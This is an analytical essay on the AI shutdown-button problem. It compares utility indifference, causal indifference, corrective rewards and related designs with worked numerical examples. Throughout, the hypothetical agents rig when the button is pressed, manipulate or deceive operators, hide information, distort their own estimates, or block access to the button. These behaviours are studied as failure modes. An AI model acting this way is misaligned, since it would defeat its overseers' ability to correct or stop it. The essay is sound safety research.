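| | Episodes | Episodes in the log | Average payoff in the log | Average payoff over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 500 | 300 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Bold | 500 | 450 | 5.6 | 5 |

Caution looks much better than boldness, although neither affects the payoff or the button. Most cautious episodes had nervous operators, who removed the unlucky episodes. The bias is large because these operators follow a strict rule, which makes the system nearly deterministic. Automated systems may often be nearly deterministic too, so the reassuring findings from epidemiology may not apply to their logs.

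If the agent chooses its action by tossing a coin, mood has no influence on the action, and the path from action to payoff is closed. The log still lacks the unlucky episodes with nervous operators, but it lacks as many cautious ones as bold ones, so both actions average 6.7. That is higher than the true 5, but the error is the same for both actions, so it favors neither. A planner that treats its action as an intervention can calculate the same result if it has a correct causal model. If the log records the operators' mood, designers can also compare the actions separately for each mood. Both actions average 10 with nervous operators and 5 with relaxed ones.

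An agent that trusts the log will always be cautious. Once it chooses for itself, its cautious episodes will average 6.7 in the new log instead of the 8.3 it expected. But 6.7 is still more than the 5.6 it expects from boldness, so it has no reason to switch. It would stay cautious even if caution lowered the value of each episode by 1 unit, because the average would still be 5.7. The error would show only if designers made the agent try boldness now and then.

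As with the stroke patients, the association is still valid for prediction, so the best guess for the payoff of a cautious episode in the old log is 8.3.

### Choosing an act because it is good news

Philosophers have a long-running dispute about whether to treat one's own choice as an observation or as an intervention. Evidential decision theory rates an act A by

Σ P(s | A) · V(A, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world and V is the value of doing A in that state. Causal decision theory replaces P(s | A) with the probability that s would hold if the agent brought A about, which one can write as P(s | do(A)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the difference as whether an outcome depends on the act causally or merely evidentially.

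Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses a Rolex to illustrate the difference between evidence and causation. Learning that you own one is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer.

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave the causal theory one of its classic formulations, based on statements of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen" rather than on do(). *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, by Dorst, explains that their version multiplies the probability that each such statement is true by the value of the outcome, then adds up the results.

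The theories disagree in the smoking-gene case, which *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists among the best-known counterexamples to evidential theories under the name "Fisher's smoking gene problem". The case supposes, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) draws it as smoking ← gene → cancer.

Say that half the population carries the gene. Of the carriers, 80 per cent smoke and 30 per cent get cancer. Of the others, 20 per cent smoke and 5 per cent get cancer. Then 25 per cent of smokers get cancer, compared with 10 per cent of non-smokers. Someone who values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100 would rate the two options as follows:

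| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 10 − 25 = −15 | −10 |
| Causal | 10 − 17.5 = −7.5 | −17.5 |

The causal theory uses the overall cancer rate of 17.5 per cent for both options, because giving up cigarettes cannot change a person's genes. It therefore recommends smoking. The simple evidential theory recommends abstaining, which gives up a pleasure for better news about a gene the person already has or lacks.

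Lewis was criticizing this kind of reasoning when he wrote in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted in 1988) that the non-causal theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes the policy as favoring acts that provide good news even when they make the world worse. Lewis's complaint concerned Newcomb problems, in which an act is a sign of something it does not cause. In the original problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second box containing a thousand. Leaving the thousand is good news about the closed box but does not change what is in it. Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him, and Vassend calls the debate a stalemate.

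### Why causal decision theory does not cure the agent with the arm

The examples contain three errors that are easy to confuse. Blaming smoking for a cancer that a gene causes ignores a **common cause**. Inferring from inpatients that diabetes protects the gallbladder **conditions on a collider**. Giving up smoking to lower one's chance of having the gene **treats an act as evidence**. This third error requires a false association, which either of the other two can supply.

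The log from the nervous operators involves a collider, but the association reaches the action only because mood influenced the action. Treating the action as an intervention removes that influence. In the arm example, by contrast, the path runs from the action to the button. An intervention on the action deletes only the arrows that point into it, so it correctly keeps the arrow to the button, which represents the arm pressing it.

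The next table compares each theory's scores when the agent averages U_N over all cases and when it averages only over cases without a press. For the nervous operators, we assume the evidential agent believes its own choices still follow the operators' mood, as the choices in the log did.

| | Nervous operators: cautious / bold | Coin: build the arm / watch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, all cases | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
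| Causal, all cases | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Evidential, cases without a press | 8.3 / 5.6 | 10 / 5 |
| Causal, cases without a press | 6.7 / 6.7 | 10 / 5 |

Switching to causal decision theory removes the preference for caution but leaves the preference for the arm untouched. Averaging over all cases removes both.

The notation in the 2015 paper reflects this. Soares and colleagues put a semicolon before the action, as in p(o ; a₁), and use the vertical bar for conditioning on whether anyone pressed the button. Nothing in their model influences the first action, so observing it and intervening on it give the same probabilities. Building the arm therefore leaves the chance of heads at one half under either theory.

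A causal decision theorist with the compensated utility function would build the arm, because doing so causes it to receive the extra compensation, which raises its expected utility from 5 to 10. The agent is right about what its action causes. The fault is in the objective, which sets the compensation by conditioning on a later event that the agent can influence.

Soares and colleagues remark that the agent's behavior "seems reminiscent" of evidential decision theory, and quote Lewis's phrase. But an evidential agent whose utility function is plain U_N, averaged over all cases, has no reason to build the arm, because building it is not evidence that the coin will land heads. So the original agent's behavior does not come from applying evidential decision theory to its own action.

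The comparison fits better if we pretend that leaving the button unpressed is an act. An evidential decision theorist would rate that act by E[U_N | S = 0], the quantity the compensated agent maximises. A causal decision theorist would rate it by the expected U_N under do(S = 0), which is 5 with or without the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual rather than conditional reasoning might help, but leave the idea to future work. On this reading the suggestion is good, but the counterfactual has to be about the button press, because applying it to the agent's action changes nothing.

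### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have an answer to the smoking-gene case. If the gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them an urge to smoke, and they can notice the urge. Vassend attributes this "tickle defence" to Ellery Eells, who set it out in 1982. The urge lies on the path between the gene and smoking:

```
smoking ◄─── urge ◄─── gene ───► cancer
```

Conditioning on the urge to smoke blocks the path. Someone who feels the urge already has the bad news, so smoking adds nothing to it. Evidential decision theory then recommends smoking, as causal decision theory does. Richard Jeffrey similarly proposed that agents should condition on having decided on an option. Vassend argues that such refinements in effect hold the common causes fixed, though evidentialists often do not describe them that way.

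The defence works in the nervous-operators example if the agent can see its instructions. An order to be cautious is a sign that the operators are nervous, so among the cases without a press, an agent that receives this order expects 8.3. It expects 8.3 whether it obeys or not, because disobeying would not make the operators more relaxed. Without such an order it expects 5.6 from either action, so in both situations the agent no longer has a reason to prefer caution.

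This requires the agent to know what moves it to act, which may be difficult. An agent that learns from a log of someone else's actions can't discover the motives by introspection. It needs the log to include the instructions or mood behind each action, and designers who didn't expect M-bias may have had no reason to record these.

The tickle defence cannot help with the arm, because nothing that inclines the agent to build it has any bearing on how the coin will land. Even if the agent knew its own motives perfectly and conditioned on having already decided to build, the arm would still score 10. Only conditioning on the coin itself would block the path, and the agent has to choose before the toss.

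## Repair by compensating the agent outcome by outcome

The agent must decide whether to build the arm before the coin lands, but its designers compensate it afterwards, so they can make the compensation depend on how the coin landed. A commenter named Karl proposed this in 2014, in an online discussion of the shutdown paper by Soares and colleagues. The paper's compensation is the average U_N of the worlds without a press, while Karl's is what U_N could still have yielded in the world the agent observed.

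### A payment that depends on the coin

If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N(a₁, o, a₂), as before. If somebody presses it, the agent receives

U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + max_b U_N(a₁, o, b) − max_b U_S(a₁, o, b).

Here b runs over the possible second actions, so max_b U_N(a₁, o, b) is the most that U_N could still have yielded after the first action a₁ and the observation o. The agent's second action changes neither maximum. After a press it therefore still does whatever is best under U_S, which is to shut down. The first and last terms then cancel and leave the best attainable U_N. Without a press, the agent earns the best attainable U_N by carrying on. Its expected utility is therefore

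E[U ; a₁] = Σ p(o ; a₁) · max_b U_N(a₁, o, b).

The table applies this to the coin, with shutting down worth 4 and the programmers again pressing 10 per cent of the time for their own reasons.

| | Chance if the agent watches | Chance if it builds the arm | Payment added | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 45% | 45% | none | 10 |
| Heads, press | 5% | 5% | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |
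| Tails, no press | 45% | 0% | none | 0 |
| Tails, press | 5% | 50% | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |

Watching scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and building the arm also scores 5. The 2015 compensation added 6 even after tails, but now the agent loses 4 after tails, which equals what it gains by shutting down.

In the causal diagram, the arm can affect the agent's score by two routes. The first runs from the action to the button, back to luck and on to U_N. The button is a collider on this route, which stays blocked because the score no longer averages over only the worlds where the button stayed up. The second runs from the action through the button to the combined utility, since the button determines which utility function applies. The compensation blocks this route by making the total the same whether or not the button is pressed. The covariance that rewarded sorting under the plain mixture is then always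 zero.

The other schemes that exploited the 2015 compensation also fail. The lottery ticket with its device scores −0.9, so the agent takes the guaranteed 900,000. The machine that does damage after tails scores −5, which is its true value.

With this repair, the plan with a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that would horrify the programmers scores 14.5 whether or not the agent stops them from reacting. The agent has no reason to interfere with the programmers, but it also has no reason to avoid a plan that they would want to stop. It would choose this plan over a guaranteed score of 10 and leave the programmers to press the button in time.

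### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same kind of payment for what they call a "seamless transition". They want an agent to maximise one reward function, R, until a certain time, planning as if it would do so forever, and then to maximise another, R′. At the changeover, the agent gets a one-off "corrective reward":

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h).

The history h is everything the agent has done and observed so far. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could still expect under the old function R, and V(R′, h) is what it expects to earn under the new function R′. If R is U_N, R′ is U_S, and h consists of the first action and the observation, the formula gives Karl's payment. Both terms depend on the actual history, so neither is an average over worlds selected by whether a button is pressed.

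Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for R before the changeover and for R′ after it. In their proof, the changeover comes at a set time, but the terms cancel in the same way for any history that ends in a press.

The wristband robot receives this correction when it switches from working at the door to working at the bar. If it gives everyone a wristband, the corrective reward cancels whatever it then expects to earn from drinks, leaving only the penalties for mistakes that staff correct. The robot therefore judges by looks, which leads to fewer mistakes, and it still serves everyone who has a wristband.

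Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the arrangement is unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′, h), which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the correction but also restores a faint incentive to cause a press. If the designers leave the agent 1 per cent of its shutdown utility of 4, each press is worth an extra 0.04 to it.

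### Bob walks to Tower Bridge

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the switch between two utility functions as an unsolved problem. In its imagined dialogue, a computer scientist who has failed to balance the two functions suggests "some other clever idea". According to the supplement, this idea amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button, a belief that gives the AI a reason to terrify its user after a setback.

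The 2025 online post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints this passage. One reader replied there with a counterexample he had devised independently. He later learned that it closely resembled utility indifference with a known fix for the problem of managing the news.

In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his reward according to where he is at that moment. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10 to make up for the longer walk. The adjustment also depends on current traffic. It doesn't require impossible calculations, because the rule can be part of Bob's contract from the start, or an actuary who knows everything that happened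 can work out the payment afterwards.

Compensating Bob outcome by outcome removes his incentive to have the button pressed when the roads are jammed. Suppose clear and jammed roads are equally likely, and he would reach the bridge with 40 minutes to spare on clear roads and 20 on jammed ones. Under the 2015 compensation, he would arrange for someone to press the button whenever the roads were jammed. The roads would then be clear whenever the button wasn't pressed, so he would expect £40 whether or not it was pressed. The device in the example pays him as if he had 20 minutes to spare when the roads are jammed, so he expects £30 with or without the arrangement.

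The reader says this "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching goals without giving the AI an incentive to control the button. He is right about that problem if the payments are accurate. The supplement's objection does apply to the 2015 compensation, since Soares and colleagues prove that their agent acts as if nobody will press the button. But Karl's agent acts as if it had a different false belief, that people may well press the button but it will carry on maximising U_N even if they do. An agent that acts as if the button does nothing has no reason to scare people into pressing it. A footnote in the supplement also limits the objection to some of the ideas its writers have seen.

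The supplement calls for more than indifference, however. The AI should preserve the code behind the button and install the same button in any other AI it builds. The reader's own example does not meet this standard. Bob would not give up one minute to take a route that passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral, because the device would make up for any extra distance to the cathedral.

The disagreement matters because the supplement treats difficulties with small models as a sign of difficulties with real AI. It describes workshops whose participants, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, found no really good solution. If a commenter had already found a way in 2014 to remove the incentive to manage the news, that incentive is weak evidence that the whole problem is hard. The lack of any incentive to prepare for shutdown is better evidence.

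### Making the agent prepare for shutdown

The agent that writes software for heavy machinery has the same flaw as Bob. Karl's payment, like the 2015 compensation, covers the whole loss in U_S, so the agent still leaves out the code that stops the machines safely. It would do the same when writing a successor to itself.

Indifference also doesn't prevent accidents. Another participant in the 2014 discussion imagined programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm. An agent that makes paperclips might take the arm apart for its metal without intending to resist shutdown.

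One remedy proposed in the discussion was to reward the agent, even when nobody presses, for keeping a good shutdown available. The first version added the average U_S of the worlds with a press, so the agent maximised E[U_N | S = 0] + E[U_S | S = 1]. Karl objected that the agent would now try to raise both terms by influencing which worlds have a press. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 after heads and 6 after tails. Watching the coin scores 5 + 3 = 8. Building the arm leaves only heads among the worlds without a press and mostly tails among the worlds with one, so it scores 10 + 5.5 = 15.5.

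The version that avoids this adds the best attainable value of the other function in each outcome:

- without a press, U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) + max_b U_S(a₁, o, b)
- with a press, U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + max_b U_N(a₁, o, b).

Either way, the total is the best attainable U_N plus the best attainable U_S. In the last example, heads is worth 10 + 0 = 10 and tails is worth 0 + 6 = 6, so both actions score the average, 8. For the machinery, writing the code scores 10 + 4 = 14 and leaving it out scores 10.1 − 1,000 = −989.9, so the agent writes the code.

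Designers can also weight the two functions, U_S by p and U_N by 1 − p. The agent then prepares as if it will have to shut down with probability p, whatever it observes. Karl's original design is the limit as p approaches zero. In the machinery example, any p above about one in 10,000 makes the agent write the code.

The drawback is that p is unrelated to the real probability of a press. It has to be fixed, because an agent whose weights followed the real probability could gain by changing that probability. Suppose p is one half and the real chance of a press is one in 1,000. A safeguard that lowers U_N by 3 and improves the shutdown outcome by 4 looks worthwhile to the agent, although its expected benefit is only 0.004. The agent therefore fails the fifth requirement, that it simply maximise U_N while the button is up.

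Soares and colleagues saw this tension between the fourth and fifth requirements and asked how much time and effort an agent should spend preserving its shutdown behavior. They rejected "at all costs" because an agent might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

No single weight suits both small and large decisions. If an agent expects to gain millions of units of U_N by acting fast, it may decide against making its helpers stoppable, and these are probably the decisions where a working button matters most. A weight large enough to prevent this could make the agent neglect its ordinary work. The solution proposed in the discussion was to design U_S to penalise large failures more heavily than small ones, which makes U_S harder to write.

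Holtman also has the agent calculate the balancing term when someone presses the button, and says his agents meet all five requirements. They have an incentive to protect key parts of the mechanism that makes them accept correction. His proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and he notes that in other universes some forces may be strong enough to break the safety features. He also reports that a later paper describes an agent that provably meets all five requirements but is still less corrigible than one would like.

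### What U_N is worth after a press

Both designs need a value for U_N in worlds where someone pressed the button. The obvious choice is the utility the agent would have received by ignoring the press, but this can give the agent a reason to prevent presses, because a press may have other consequences. Suppose operators cut the power whenever the agent carries on after a press. Heads with a press is then worth 0 instead of 10, and watching the coin scores 4.5. Preventing every press would raise the score to 5, so the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to do so.

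*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a similar objection to compensating an AI with the utility it expects once it has reached the "button state". This may not remove the incentive to avoid that state, or to become an agent without a button. The paper instead suggests giving the AI the utility it would expect if it avoided shutdown. Designers can't calculate this by averaging over worlds where the button isn't pressed, because that would bring back the 2015 compensation. They would have to hold the coin's result fixed and change only whether the button is pressed, which is an intervention on the selection event.

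*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) turns the hypothetical case into a real option. Its agent can reject any update to its goal, including a shutdown signal, without penalty. The agent values accepting an update as much as rejecting it, plus a constant bonus, so it accepts. An agent on its way to a target then has no reason to make a detour to prevent a shutdown signal, because the detour takes time and the agent can reject the signal without penalty.

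### Payments based on the agent's own estimates

In the small model, the agent can calculate the best attainable U_N exactly. A real agent would have to estimate it, and after a press nobody would find out whether the estimate was right.

Even if the agent doesn't deliberately distort its estimates, errors in them can give it a reason to want the button pressed. Suppose two plans are both worth 10, but the agent independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 12 in three cases out of four, so it averages 11. The agent therefore earns 10 if it carries out a plan, but receives an average of 11 in compensation if somebody presses the button. An agent that knew this about itself would want people to press. It could correct its estimates for the tendency to pick whichever plan it overrates, but the designers would be relying on it to do so. A second agent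 paid according to the first one's estimates might also look for situations in which those estimates were wrong.

The online post *Double Corrigibility* points out that an agent expecting a change of goal also gains by deliberately altering its estimator so that the old goal looks more rewarding and the new one less. Suppose carrying on is really worth 10 and shutting down 4, so the correct compensation is 6. If the altered estimator gives 12 and 3, the compensation is 9, and the agent ends up with 4 + 9 = 13 instead of 10. It will not distort its estimator completely, because it needs the same estimator for later decisions.

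The post proposes a second compensation to cancel any increase in payments the agent expects from changing its estimator. The agent could still improve its estimates for other reasons. But the agent calculates this compensation with its current estimator, so the method removes only the advantages that estimator predicts. According to a note added to the post, a later version has replaced it.

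## Repair by intervening on the selection event

Designers can correct the average that the agent maximises instead of the compensation it receives after a press. Under the 2015 compensation, that average is E[U_N | S = 0], the normal utility the agent expects in the cases where nobody presses the button. The repair replaces it with E[U_N | do(S = 0)], the normal utility the agent would expect if something prevented the button from being pressed in every case, whatever the agent, the programmers or the coin did.

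### Holding the button up

Holding the button up deletes the arrows from the action and from luck into the button, so the button is no longer a collider. The arm still swings down after tails, but the button does not move, so the agent has to count the tails. Watching the coin and building the arm then both score 5.

The devices attached to the die and the lottery ticket no longer inflate the agent's score, nor do supervisors who press more often after tails. If a press affects U_N only by making the agent stop, holding the button up gives the true average over all cases, without the error that conditioning introduces.

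### Causal indifference

An agent that maximises only E[U_N | do(S = 0)] has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Carey and Everitt analyse a design that adds such a reason, which they call "causal indifference" and credit to Jessica Taylor. It maximises

E[U_N | do(S = 0)] + E[U_S | do(S = 1)].

The agent chooses one policy covering both of its actions and scores it by adding its values in two imagined worlds, one where the button stays up whatever happens and one where it goes down whatever happens. Designers may weight the two terms differently, but the agent cannot change the weights. In the coin example, with shutdown worth 4, watching and building the arm both score 5 + 4 = 9. The agent that writes software for heavy machinery now includes the code that stops the machines safely, because the second term includes the whole loss from leaving it out.

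Carey and Everitt prove a guarantee for this design. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements: the system shuts down whenever the human asks, the human stays vigilant, and shutting down would not leave the human with negative expected utility. They call the last requirement caution. Let U_S be a penalty of k for failing to shut down. The design then produces a shutdown instructable policy for some k if two conditions hold:

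1. For every sufficiently large k, the policies that score highest keep the human vigilant and are cautious.
2. At least one available policy always obeys.

Their guarantee for the 2015 compensation needs more assumptions than the one for causal indifference. The agent must still be able to obey after whichever first action it prefers, every policy must be cautious, and a request must be possible but not certain under every policy. Even with these assumptions, the guarantee covers only requests that people actually make, while causal indifference also covers requests they might have made.

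Much depends on the first condition, which assumes that the agent will not undermine the human's judgement. Carey and Everitt give an example where it fails. The human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and manipulation may stop a human who wants shutdown from requesting it. Manipulation also raises the agent's normal reward. The causally indifferent agent has no incentive either to prevent the request or to preserve it, so it manipulates. The human's expected utility is then −1/4, below the zero that Carey and Everitt treat as neutral.

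The intervention removes the agent's incentive to rig the button, but it also removes its incentive to keep people informed so that they can use the button well. In the earlier example where shutdown is always worth 5, showing the programmers the coin, hiding it and building the arm all score 5 + 5 = 10. If showing them the coin lowered the score by 0.1, the agent would hide it.

### Two meanings of indifference

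Carey and Everitt write that indifference methods, including both the 2015 compensation and causal indifference, remove the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction. They describe the agents under both methods as imagining that their first decision does not influence the instruction. Yet the score they give for the 2015 compensation is the conditional expectation E[U_N | S = 0].

In the coin example, suppose building the arm subtracts 1 from the agent's score. An agent that conditions on the button scores building at 9 and watching at 5, so it builds the arm to control the button. An agent that intervenes on the button scores building at 4 and watching at 5, so it watches. Their statement therefore holds for agents that intervene on the button but not for agents that condition on it.

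The conditioning agent is indifferent to how often presses happen but still cares which worlds they happen in. Carey and Everitt's guarantee for the 2015 compensation still holds despite this objection, because they separately assume that the policies with the highest conditional score keep the human vigilant.

### A button that sometimes fails

Designers can imitate the intervention with a physical device. In Armstrong's original version of utility indifference, the shutdown signal travels along a wire that very occasionally fails at random. If the signal gets through, the agent's compensation depends on what U_N averages in the cases where someone pressed the button but the signal failed. The agent's score is then

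P(S = 0) · E[U_N | S = 0] + P(S = 1) · E[U_N | S = 1, signal fails].

Suppose again that the programmers press 10 per cent of the time for their own reasons. If the agent watches the coin, both averages are 5, and so is the score. If it builds the arm, the 45 per cent of cases without a press are all heads and average 10. The other 55 per cent of cases have a press, with heads in 5 per cent of all cases and tails in 50 per cent. Since the wire fails at random, the failures contain heads and tails in the same proportions as the presses, and U_N averages 10 × 5/55, or about 0.91. The score is 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 0.91, which is again 5.

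This works because the failures are a random sample of the presses. An agent that could influence the wire could bias the sample by pressing the button every time and making the signal fail only if a lottery ticket won. The score would then count only winning tickets.

Another version uses a three-sided die. One side, with a small probability ε, activates a mechanism that stops the button from going down. Another, also with probability ε, activates one that pushes it down. The third side does nothing. The agent receives q · U_N if the first mechanism acts, (1 − q) · U_S if the second acts, and 0 otherwise, where q is a fixed weight. Its expected utility is

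ε · (q · E[U_N | do(S = 0)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(S = 1)]).

When ε is 0.001 and q is 0.5, both actions in the coin example score 0.0045. The scores are small because ε multiplies every action's score, but this does not change how the agent ranks its actions.

The agent must see the button but not the die. When the button goes down, the agent can rule out the side of the die that blocks the press. Its choice then matters only if the die forced the press, so it shuts down. If it learned that the die had neither forced nor blocked the press, every option would be worth 0 and it would have no reason to shut down. Even when the device works, the agent has a reason to gather resources before the press and to put off important decisions until it knows which utility function applies.

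### Why the device must be independent of luck

Armstrong and O'Rourke give general requirements for such devices, which they call "causal counterfactuals". Two auxiliary events determine the agent's reward. One stands in for a press and switches on U_S, and the other stands in for no press and switches on U_N. The requirements are:

- The agent cannot change the probability of either event.
- Neither event is ever more likely than the button state it stands for, whatever policy the agent follows.
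- Each event is independent of the reward it switches on.
- At least one of the two events always remains possible.

Once a press is certain, the event representing no press has probability zero, and the agent maximises U_S. This gives people real control, which the policy counterfactual does not, because it makes the agent respond to what would have happened under a default policy.

If the event and the reward are independent, their covariance is zero. Suppose a device jams the button 1 per cent of the time, and the agent receives U_N when it jams. The agent can choose between jamming it at random and jamming it only after heads, equally often. Random jams give an expected reward of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and jams after heads give 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. The agent cannot change the probability of a jam, but without the independence requirement it could double its expected reward by choosing when the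 jams happen.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this to the wristband robot. The robot now gains 1 for serving an attendee whom staff have checked and found to be an adult, and loses 1 if they found the attendee to be under age. It cannot affect whom staff check or how old anyone is, so it gives out wristbands based on looks. At the bar it serves people with wristbands, because staff would have removed the wristband of any under-age person they checked.

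### Bets at the wrong odds

Cutting the arrows into the button also removes genuine evidence about whether it will be pressed. An agent that plans this way ignores every sign that someone is about to press it, such as a finger on the button.

In a factory example from Carey (2018), *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, pressing a button switches an agent from making chairs to making tables. Money is equally useful for both. The agent sees a finger on the button, which means that a press is 99 per cent likely. Someone offers it a coupon that pays $1 if the button is not pressed. The coupon is worth about 1 cent, but an agent that weights the two cases equally will pay up to 50 cents. Other agents could sell it such coupons repeatedly until its money ran out.

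An agent using the rare-failure version can lose everything in one bet. Suppose it owns assets worth 10 and the wire fails once in a million presses. The agent promises a businessperson that it will press its own button and hand over all its assets if the signal gets through. If the signal fails, the businessperson will pay the agent 100. The agent scores a press using only the cases where the signal fails, so it values the deal at 110, even though it will almost certainly lose all its assets.

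This does harm even if the agent is about to shut down, because its owners lose the assets. And if the press was meant to give the agent a corrected goal, the agent has nothing left to pursue it with.

The wording of a deal can also matter. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and someone offers the agent a contract that, in exchange for 1 unit of U_N, pays 2 units only if the programmers do not push it. In the imagined world where the button stays up, the programmers still push it, so the agent expects to lose 1 unit and refuses. If the contract instead pays when the button reads "not pressed", the agent accepts because it expects to gain 1 unit, but it actually loses 1 every time.

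Someone who knows how the agent works can therefore write contracts that exploit it. One proposed fix is to make the agent plan as if nothing else could depend on the button's reading. This fix would be hard to build and would give the agent another false belief.

### People who respond to a failed button

The imagined world also contains people who have just found that their shutdown button does not work. They may try to shut the agent down by other means, such as bombs, and the agent has a reason to stop them.

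Suppose people will want to press the button 20 per cent of the time and will destroy the agent's work if the button fails, reducing U_N from 10 to 0. With the button held up, the agent expects a U_N of 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it leaves people alone. If it can manipulate them into never wanting to stop it, and doing so reduces U_N by 1, it expects 9. It therefore manipulates them to prevent destruction that would almost never happen, because the real button works.

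Telling people not to use force if the button fails would be a fragile solution. The agent responds to its prediction of what they would do, and they might reasonably refuse to leave a dangerous machine running.

*Stop button towards a causal solution* includes an objection to a design that intervenes on people's wish to press the button instead of on the button itself. The agent might notice that people want to press for ordinary reasons, conclude that this is not the kind of wish its goal refers to, and lock the doors to the button. The three-sided die avoids this only as long as the agent cannot tell a forced press from an ordinary one.

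### Letting the weights follow the evidence

Carey tries to reduce both problems by letting the agent learn from the finger. The agent weights each combination of finger and button by its probability under some other, fixed policy, so its own choices cannot change the weights. When a finger is on the button, a press gets 99 times as much weight as no press. The agent then pays only about 1 cent for the coupon and has little reason to defend itself against people who might dismantle it if the button jammed.

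This creates a worse danger because an agent whose model is wrong could become sure that nobody will press the button. It would then stop preparing for shutdown and might resist it. Carey considers this objection fatal, since people need a shutdown button most when the agent is malfunctioning.

Carey's final version therefore sets a minimum weight for the case where the button is pressed. Suppose the minimum is 10 per cent, the real chance of a press is 1 per cent, and the agent has not yet seen whether anyone is near the button. The agent then gives a press a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. It will pay up to 10.9 cents for a coupon that pays $1 after a press, although the coupon is worth 1 cent. The agent still makes bad bets, but it always has some reason to be ready for shutdown.

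Such bets matter little if the agent can shut down easily with the resources it already has. They could matter much more in a volatile world, where keeping shutdown possible takes constant effort. Carey also warns that an agent whose goal depends on the button may become too curious about it, and might even take a person apart to check whether they had pressed it.

### Can any design avoid bad bets?

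Carey could not see how to avoid bad bets while always giving some weight to shutdown. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives a reason to expect this difficulty. It considers two conditions on an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to some event:

- **Sane bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
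- **Indifference:** if one action is better than another both when the event happens and when it does not, the agent prefers it, even if the actions make the event more or less likely.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. An agent that is supposed to be indifferent to the result can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is so persuasive that the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country. The last column adds the score of an agent that gives each result a fixed weight of one half.

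| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | True expected payoff | Score with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

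If the courier goes to Northland, an agent that satisfies sane betting prefers a bet on Southland to a bet on Northland. Sending the same bet to Southland pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so under indifference the agent prefers to send it there. But if the courier goes to Southland, under sane betting the agent prefers a bet on Northland, and under indifference it prefers to send that bet to Northland. This is the option it started with, so its preferences are circular.

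An agent therefore has to give up one of the conditions. With causal indifference, it does not make sane bets, and in this example it chooses a true payoff of 0.1 over one of 0.8. With the outcome-by-outcome payment, it bets at the true odds but is not indifferent, so it would press its own button if it held a ticket that paid out after a press.

Sane betting isn't always desirable either. A commenter on the proof imagines an AI that could raise human intelligence through careful trials, or do it sooner with a virus that also makes people love the AI. People are unlikely to press the button under either plan, so sane betting requires the AI to choose the virus if that gives higher utility. But after the virus, people would leave the button alone only because the virus had changed what they want.

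A newer approach also has the agent disregard some probabilities. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. He proves that, given some other conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He argues that this keeps the agent useful and possible to shut down. But such an agent seems likely to misjudge bets on when it will be shut down.

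### Two subagents with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, use the same two interventions but do not add the scores together. Their AI contains two subagents, one that maximises E[U_N | do(S = 0)] and one that maximises E[U_S | do(S = 1)]. If the subagents do not agree on an action, the AI takes a default action.

Each subagent is sure that the button will give it control, so each agrees to hand over control if it is wrong. Once the button determines which subagent is right, that subagent controls the AI completely. Until then, either can veto any plan it considers worse than the default. The shutdown subagent would presumably veto building a helper that nobody could stop.

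Wentworth and Lorell are least confident that the AI will leave the button alone. One commenter objected that both subagents could gain by controlling it. Suppose three cases are equally likely. People press the button in the first case and do not press it in the second, and U_N and U_S are both 0 in either case. In the third, the AI wins a lottery and gains control of the button, which is worth 6 under U_N and −6 under U_S. The subagents decide beforehand what the AI will do with the button if it wins.

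| | Leave the button up | Press it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N, averaged over cases without a press | 3 | 0 |
| U_S, averaged over cases with a press | 0 | −3 |
| U_N, with the button held up | 2 | 2 |
| U_S, with the button held down | −2 | −2 |

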